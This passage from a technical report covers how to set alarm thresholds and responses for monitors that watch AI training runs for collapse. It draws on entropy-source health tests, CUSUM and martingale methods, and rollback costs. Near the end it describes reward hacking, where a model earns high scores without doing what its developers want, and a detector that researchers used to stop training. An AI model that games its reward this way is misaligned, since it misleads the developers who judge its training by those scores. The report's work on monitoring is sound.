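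Planted tasks test the agent's behaviour directly. The agent's memory has to stay frozen during the test, or the agent could store the answers. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou froze it in their experiments. The test also needs enough tasks to detect small differences. In a separate experiment, they gave an agent 30 tasks with useful, wrong or no stored skills. It succeeded on 40% with useful skills, 20% with wrong ones and 23% with none. The gap between wrong skills and no skills is about one task, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

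The tasks also have to include cases where the false belief would make the agent fail. If every planted export had fewer than 10,000 rows, the sales agent would pass the test each time.

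## Setting alarm thresholds and responding to alarms

To use any of these measures as an alarm, developers have to choose a threshold and decide how to respond when it is crossed. For the Repetition Count and Adaptive Proportion Tests, designers can use formulas to calculate the cutoffs once they have stated the source's entropy. Developers have no such formula for training monitors, and a badly chosen threshold can halt a healthy run or let a failing one continue.

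### What a cutoff depends on

NIST requires designers to state how much entropy their noise source provides and to justify the figure with a technical argument. The source must also be stationary, meaning that the probabilities of its outputs do not change over time, so a cutoff calculated in the laboratory still applies years later. Kelsey recommends that a source deliver more entropy than its designers claim, which leaves room for some decline before security suffers.

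According to Hill, most real sources are not stationary and do not produce independent samples, which is partly why the standard cutoffs have such low power.

A training run is not stationary, because developers want the model to change. It also usually lacks a stated requirement for external signal, and without one there can be no margin. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* suggests limits on synthetic data, such as 30% to 50% for instruction-following models and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning, but reports no experiment that justifies these figures.

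A developer could still set a cutoff for the data entering a loop. In the version of the heights example with a fixed spread, 10 real heights in every hundred keep the typical error at about 2.3 cm, and 20 would keep it at about 1.7 cm. A developer who can tolerate 2.3 cm could supply 20 and set the alarm at 10. This cutoff stays valid as the model changes because it applies to the data. But nobody can yet calculate the equivalent cutoff for a real language model.

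### Baselines from a few healthy runs

When no formula fits, an engineer can measure a healthy source and choose a cutoff that the source almost never reaches. For the Adaptive Proportion Test, Hill recommends measuring about 10W/α samples, where W is the window length and α is the false alarm rate. With W = 512 and α = 2^−20, that is about 5.4 billion samples, enough to expect about ten false alarms at the right cutoff. At a million samples per second, collecting them takes about an hour and a half.

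A laboratory may have only a few comparable training runs. Thousands of readings from one run can't replace readings from more runs, because they all share that run's peculiarities. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest reading from n healthy runs. If the next healthy run's highest reading is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold. The false alarm rate is therefore one in three with two earlier runs, and reducing it to 5% requires 19.

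*SciCheck* (2026), which describes a method for detecting fabricated training runs, shows that settings can meet a false-alarm limit with some random seeds and exceed it with another. The researchers chose settings that rejected fewer than 5% of honest runs for each of two seeds. With a third seed, the average rejection rates for three types of network were 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6%, mostly because of unusual reference runs.

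Runs with the same settings can end differently. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, while their validation loss (the error on data held back from training) kept improving. One seed led to collapse on one graphics card but not on another.

### A false alarm budget

Suppose a developer reads 20 monitors at each of 5,000 training steps, making 100,000 readings. With a false alarm rate of 10^−5 per reading, a healthy run will have one false alarm on average. With a rate of 2^−20, there will be about one false alarm in every ten healthy runs. NIST recommends rates between 2^−20 and 2^−40 for its two approved tests.

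Dependence between readings changes how false alarms cluster, but not these averages. At a false-alarm rate of 10^−5, independent readings would produce at least one false alarm in about 63% of healthy runs. If all 20 monitors always raised their alarms together, at most 5% of healthy runs would have false alarms, but each affected run would have at least 20. Readings can also depend on earlier ones, as in the GPT-2 example, where a false alarm lasted two generations.

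A developer can set a safe false-alarm rate per reading without knowing how the readings depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). In a run of 100,000 readings, keeping that chance to at most 5% allows a rate of 0.05 / 100,000 = 5 × 10^−7 per reading.

If healthy readings follow a bell curve, tightening the false-alarm rate from 10^−5 to 5 × 10^−7 raises the threshold only slightly, from about 4.3 to 4.9 standard deviations above the average. But the bell curve is an assumption, and a handful of healthy runs is too few to measure how often readings stray that far.

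### Tests that allow constant checking

Many statistical tests assume that the researcher decides in advance how much data to collect. Repeating such a test at the 5% level after every new reading will eventually produce a false alarm in a healthy run.

A test martingale avoids this problem. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the run is healthy, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the claim were true. If M_t is the gambler's money after t readings, then in a healthy run

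E[M_t | all earlier readings] ≤ M_{t−1}

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) sets out the resulting guarantee, known as Ville's inequality:

P(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This holds however often anyone checks.

Suppose a developer allows at most 2% of the answers a verifier accepts to be wrong, and auditors check a random sample of accepted answers. The gambler bets that 10% are actually wrong. Each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's money by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. If exactly 2% are wrong, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair.

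With α = 1/1,000, the alarm goes off at $1,000. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong from the start, the alarm goes off after about 90 audits on average. The test requires only that in a healthy run, the next audited answer has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, whatever happened before, so the model does not have to be stationary.

A long healthy period makes this test slow to detect a new fault. After 500 audits with 2% wrong answers, the gambler would have less than a billionth of a dollar, and once a fault began, it would take about 300 audits to bring the money back to $1. CUSUM, a standard method for detecting changes, solves this by resetting the money to $1 whenever it falls below that.

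With the top-ups, a false alarm will eventually happen, but with a threshold of $1,000 the average wait for one is at least 1,000 audits. Raising the threshold to $100,000 makes that guaranteed minimum 100 times longer, while the average time to detect the fault grows only from about 90 audits to about 140. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove similar limits on false alarms for data that need not be independent or follow a known distribution.

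Researchers already use such methods to monitor text while a model generates it. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a CUSUM detector took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the start of a made-up passage, while a simpler detector with the same false alarm rate took 31. These figures count only the passages each detector caught. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that its detector does not meet the conditions for a mathematical guarantee, so its false alarm rate has to be measured in experiments.

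### Change detection during training

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, applied CUSUM to the training of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each of three runs trained normally for 300 steps and then split into four branches. One stayed healthy, one had a learning rate 15 times too high, one trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, and one switched to mathematics problems with a learning rate eight times the normal rate.

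Five statistics described the model's internal representations, mostly their spread, and Wang tested each for both rises and falls. Wang set the thresholds using the healthy branches of two runs and tested them on the third, repeating this so that each run was the test run once.

The ten tests together detected every change within 60 steps. They also raised a false alarm on the unseen healthy branch all three times, even with thresholds equivalent to 12 to 20 standard deviations. The healthy runs differed from one another by more than the readings varied within a run. Under the union bound, each test could have a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%, but a rate measured from two healthy runs can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

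A simpler monitor did better than the ten tests. Wang measured how poorly the model predicted a fixed set of held-out text and set the threshold three standard deviations above the healthy average. This monitor raised no false alarms and detected every change within 30 steps. The ten tests detected a change sooner in only one of nine comparisons, by ten steps.

Alarms also went off on the mathematics branch, although training there was achieving its goal. The model's loss on new mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.58 to 2.98. A threshold can't determine whether that tradeoff is acceptable, so the developer has to decide beforehand which abilities the model must keep.

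*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested CUSUM and two similar methods on small image models trained without labels. Kakati had generated the images and so could measure when a model lost information about them. The best combinations of method and signal caught nine of 26 declines within ten epochs (rounds of training) of the decline starting. They also raised false alarms in two to seven of 13 runs without a decline.

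Another signal, which Kakati first computed by mistake, caught 23 to 25 of the declines with at most one false alarm. But it required knowledge of how the images had been generated, which no one would have in a real training run. As with noise sources, a test was much more powerful when matched to a particular failure.

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a few training runs may still have a high false alarm rate. One monitor in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) detected the change in all 30 altered runs and raised no alarms in ten unaltered ones. With only ten unaltered runs, a false alarm rate as high as 26% is still compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

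None of these experiments measured a loop's supply of external signal. No published work appears to have used a test martingale to do this, although the audit example suggests it would be feasible.

### Intermittent and persistent failures

When a health test fails, the entropy source must notify the program that uses its output. NIST lets designers distinguish temporary, intermittent failures from persistent ones and set a different cutoff for each. If a source resumes after an intermittent failure, its designers need evidence that such failures are temporary and that the tests would still catch a permanent one. After a persistent failure, the source must stop producing output. An operator may reset it, for example if it is in a remote system where nobody can replace it quickly.

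Kelsey recommends tests with a higher false alarm rate, which can catch failures that very strict tests miss, and advises against shutting down at the first failed test. The table lists Kelsey's milder responses, and the counterparts in training are this report's suggestions.

| Response in an entropy source | Possible counterpart in a training loop |
|---|---|
| Stop output and run more tests | Pause training and audit a larger sample |
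| Withhold output until the test passes | Keep newly generated data out of training until readings return to normal |
| Release output but give it no credit for entropy | Train on the data but do not count them as external signal |
| Count recent failures and shut down if there are too many | Stop the run only after repeated alarms |
| Change a setting, such as the sampling speed | Lower the learning rate or the share of synthetic data |

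Counting failures can turn a weak test into a reliable one. Kelsey gives the example of tracking the last 64 tests. Suppose each test has a 1% false alarm rate and the source shuts down if eight of the last 64 fail. If the tests are independent, a healthy source has about a one in four million chance of reaching eight failures in a given set of 64. A fault that gives each test a 25% chance of failing would produce at least eight failures more than 99% of the time. Neighbouring readings from a training run are rarely independent, so the developer would have to space the readings out or require more failures.

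A noise source can recover fully from a brief disturbance, such as a temperature spike, but a model may keep what it learned during one. A developer should therefore save a checkpoint (a copy of the model and its training state) as soon as an alarm goes off, and test the model again after the readings return to normal.

*Entropy Collapse* (2026) proposes a similar distinction, between low entropy and collapse, for AI systems that learn from feedback. When entropy is low, the developer must first try permitted remedies, such as more varied prompts or new data, and declare a collapse only if these rarely restore diversity within a set period. The preprint illustrates the rule with made-up data.

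Estimating how often a remedy works would also take many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a remedy succeeds less than 5% of the time, a developer would need 59 attempts that all failed. The rule also uses diversity to measure recovery, so a remedy could pass by making the model's answers more random.

### A traffic-light scheme

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* offers the closest thing to a complete response plan for self-training. A developer tracks how well the model handles rare cases, how diverse its outputs are, and how quickly it improves with more data or computing power. Each measure has a green, amber and red range. Amber puts training into a "guarded mode", and red starts four steps:

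1. Lower the share of synthetic data and stop raising the learning rate.
2. Make the model's generated text more varied, for example by raising the temperature.
3. Add human data or give them more weight.
4. Return to the last stable checkpoint and resume more slowly, with stricter monitoring.

The review reports no test of this scheme and gives no numbers for the amber and red thresholds. It suggests basing them on statistics such as the number of standard deviations from normal, but this requires a stable baseline, which a training run lacks. Even with a stable baseline and readings that follow a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would produce about 135 false alarms in 100,000 readings.

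The second step, raising the temperature, could hide the problem because it increases diversity without adding external signal. The diversity reading might return to normal while the model continued to drift from the truth. Adding human data is the only step sure to bring in new external signal, so a developer could reasonably do that first.

Finding the last stable checkpoint is also difficult. In Kakati's experiment, the checkpoint with the lowest training loss always came from the onset of the decline or later, and was typically as poor as the final model. To choose better, a developer would need a test with known answers and would have to keep old checkpoints long enough to run the test on them.

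### The cost of stopping

Suppose one training run in ten fails, and an alarm goes off in 80% of failing runs and 20% of healthy ones. Among 100 runs, the alarm will go off in 8 failing runs and 18 healthy ones, so only 31% of the alarms are real. Suppose also that ignoring a failure wastes ten days of computing, while rolling back a healthy run wastes five.

| Response to an alarm | Average cost |
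|---|---|
| Ignore it | 3.1 days |
| Roll back at once | 3.5 days |
| Pause for a one-day audit that settles the question | 1 day |
| Save a checkpoint and keep training during the audit | 0.3 days |

These invented figures show why investigating before rolling back can be sensible. In the last row, the day's training is wasted only if the alarm is real. Continuing could do much more damage if the model is already in use, or if the loop is writing data that other systems will learn from. In those cases, a pause would be safer.

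A rollback also loses more work when the developer saves checkpoints less often. In ordinary pre-training, a step takes seconds and developers save a checkpoint every few tens or hundreds of steps, according to *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025). A reinforcement learning step can take minutes or hours, so saving after every step adds relatively little time and avoids repeating long steps. In a self-training loop, a rollback should also remove any data that the model generated after the fault began, or the restored model could learn the same errors again.

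Some developers have acted on such alarms. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers want. The researchers used it to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model to one trained with the same reward but without early stopping.

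*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that entropy collapsed in the team's smallest model, with 0.9 billion weights, during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The team responded by alternating between mathematics and programming.
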